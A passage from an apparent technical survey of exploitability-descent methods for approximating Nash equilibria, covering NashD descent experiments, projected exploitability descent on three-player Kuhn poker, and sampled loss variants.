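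The experiments are therefore the main evidence for the method. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations with a step size that started at 0.5 and shrank by a fifth every 100 iterations. They first tested games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, with ten actions per player and two to six players, and averaged over 100 games of each size. NashD descent came closest to equilibrium at every size, though the algorithm of Tsaknakis and Spirakis gave similar results for two players. Regret matching usually did badly.

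The results sometimes improved as the games grew. Large random games are easier because uniform play is already close to equilibrium, as it was in the zero-sum tests of Fasoulakis and colleagues. With six players and ten actions each, the best reply to uniform opponents gains about 0.0014 over uniform play, compared with about 0.14 with two players.

The tests on GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators, are more informative. NashD descent gave the best results on nine types of game with three to five players, including a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, majority voting and congestion games. It was not the best method on every type, and fictitious play did fairly well on most of them.

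### Projected exploitability descent

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) extends the idea to game trees. Each iteration computes a best response for every player, forms the vectors gᵢ as above, and takes a projected step on all the players' sequence-form vectors at once.

The step size at iteration t is

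α = 0.05 × 0.95^⌊t/200⌋,

so it shrinks by 5% every 200 iterations. Over the 20,000 iterations of each run, the steps fall to about 0.0003 but add up to about 199, which leaves plenty of room to cross the polytope.

Ganzfried describes Φ as non-convex but also as a sum of maxima of linear functions, which would make it convex. Each regret is actually a maximum of multilinear functions, which are linear in any one player's strategy when the others are fixed. Φ is therefore convex in each player's strategy separately, and gᵢ is an ordinary subgradient when only player i moves. But the algorithm moves all the players together, so it has only a Clarke subgradient and no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. In the example of the two partners, Φ is linear in p and in q separately, yet descent from p = q = 0.9 moves away from the equilibrium.

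The experiments use three-player Kuhn poker with enlarged decks. With d cards, each player has 4d information sets and 8d sequences, so the vectors have only 40 entries for five cards and 48 for six. Even these small games are hard to solve exactly. An earlier exact method by Ganzfried solved the four-card game in 1.1 seconds but had not solved the five-card game after eight hours.

Exploitability here is the largest regret of any player. With five cards, minimising Φ reduced exploitability to 0.0016, while minimising the largest regret directly reduced it only to 0.0236. Ganzfried attributes the difference to Φ being smoother. Another likely reason is that a subgradient of the largest regret accounts for only one player's regret, so a step that reduces that regret may increase another player's. Tsaknakis and Spirakis avoid this by including both players in their linear program.

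Ganzfried compared the method with the average strategies of fictitious play and ordinary CFR, neither of which has a guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium with three players. The results depended on the size of the deck:

- With five cards, CFR did very well for several hundred iterations and then became significantly worse. Fictitious play oscillated. Descent was slower at first but improved almost steadily, and it ended with about the same exploitability as fictitious play and a much lower Φ.
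- With six cards, fictitious play and CFR had both lower exploitability and lower Φ than descent throughout the run.

These patterns suggested combining the methods, so Ganzfried ran fictitious play for up to 1,000 iterations, then started descent from the best strategy profile it had produced. With 1,000 initial iterations, this brought both exploitability and Φ well below 10⁻⁴, better than any of the three methods alone. Starting with CFR helped less. The gain is plausible because the starting point can determine which stationary point descent approaches on a non-convex function, but the experiments do not show how often fictitious play finds a suitable starting point in other games.

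The evidence comes from one family of very small games, tested with two deck sizes and a uniform starting strategy. Ganzfried did not test the usually faster CFR+. Descent also took less time than the other methods, but this may be partly due to the implementation, since both descent and fictitious play need a best response for every player at each iteration. Three-player Leduc hold'em, a natural next test, is too large for a program that stores the sequence form explicitly.

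### Sampled and learned versions

When a game is too large to evaluate exactly, a program has to estimate Φ from samples, which biases the best-response terms upwards. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) replaces Φ with a loss that suits random sampling. The loss is convex for polymatrix games with an interior equilibrium, where every player uses every action with positive probability, so gradient descent can approximate the equilibrium in polynomial time.

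The matching game shows how this is possible even though Φ is not convex. At an interior equilibrium, all of a player's actions must have the same expected payoff, so one can penalise the differences between these payoffs instead of computing a best reply. The squared differences add up to (2p − 1)² + (2q − 1)², which is convex and zero only when both players mix evenly. But this penalty is 2 at the two pure equilibria, so minimising it cannot find them.

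*ApproxED*, the method for continuous games mentioned earlier, keeps the best-reply terms and approximates the replies instead.
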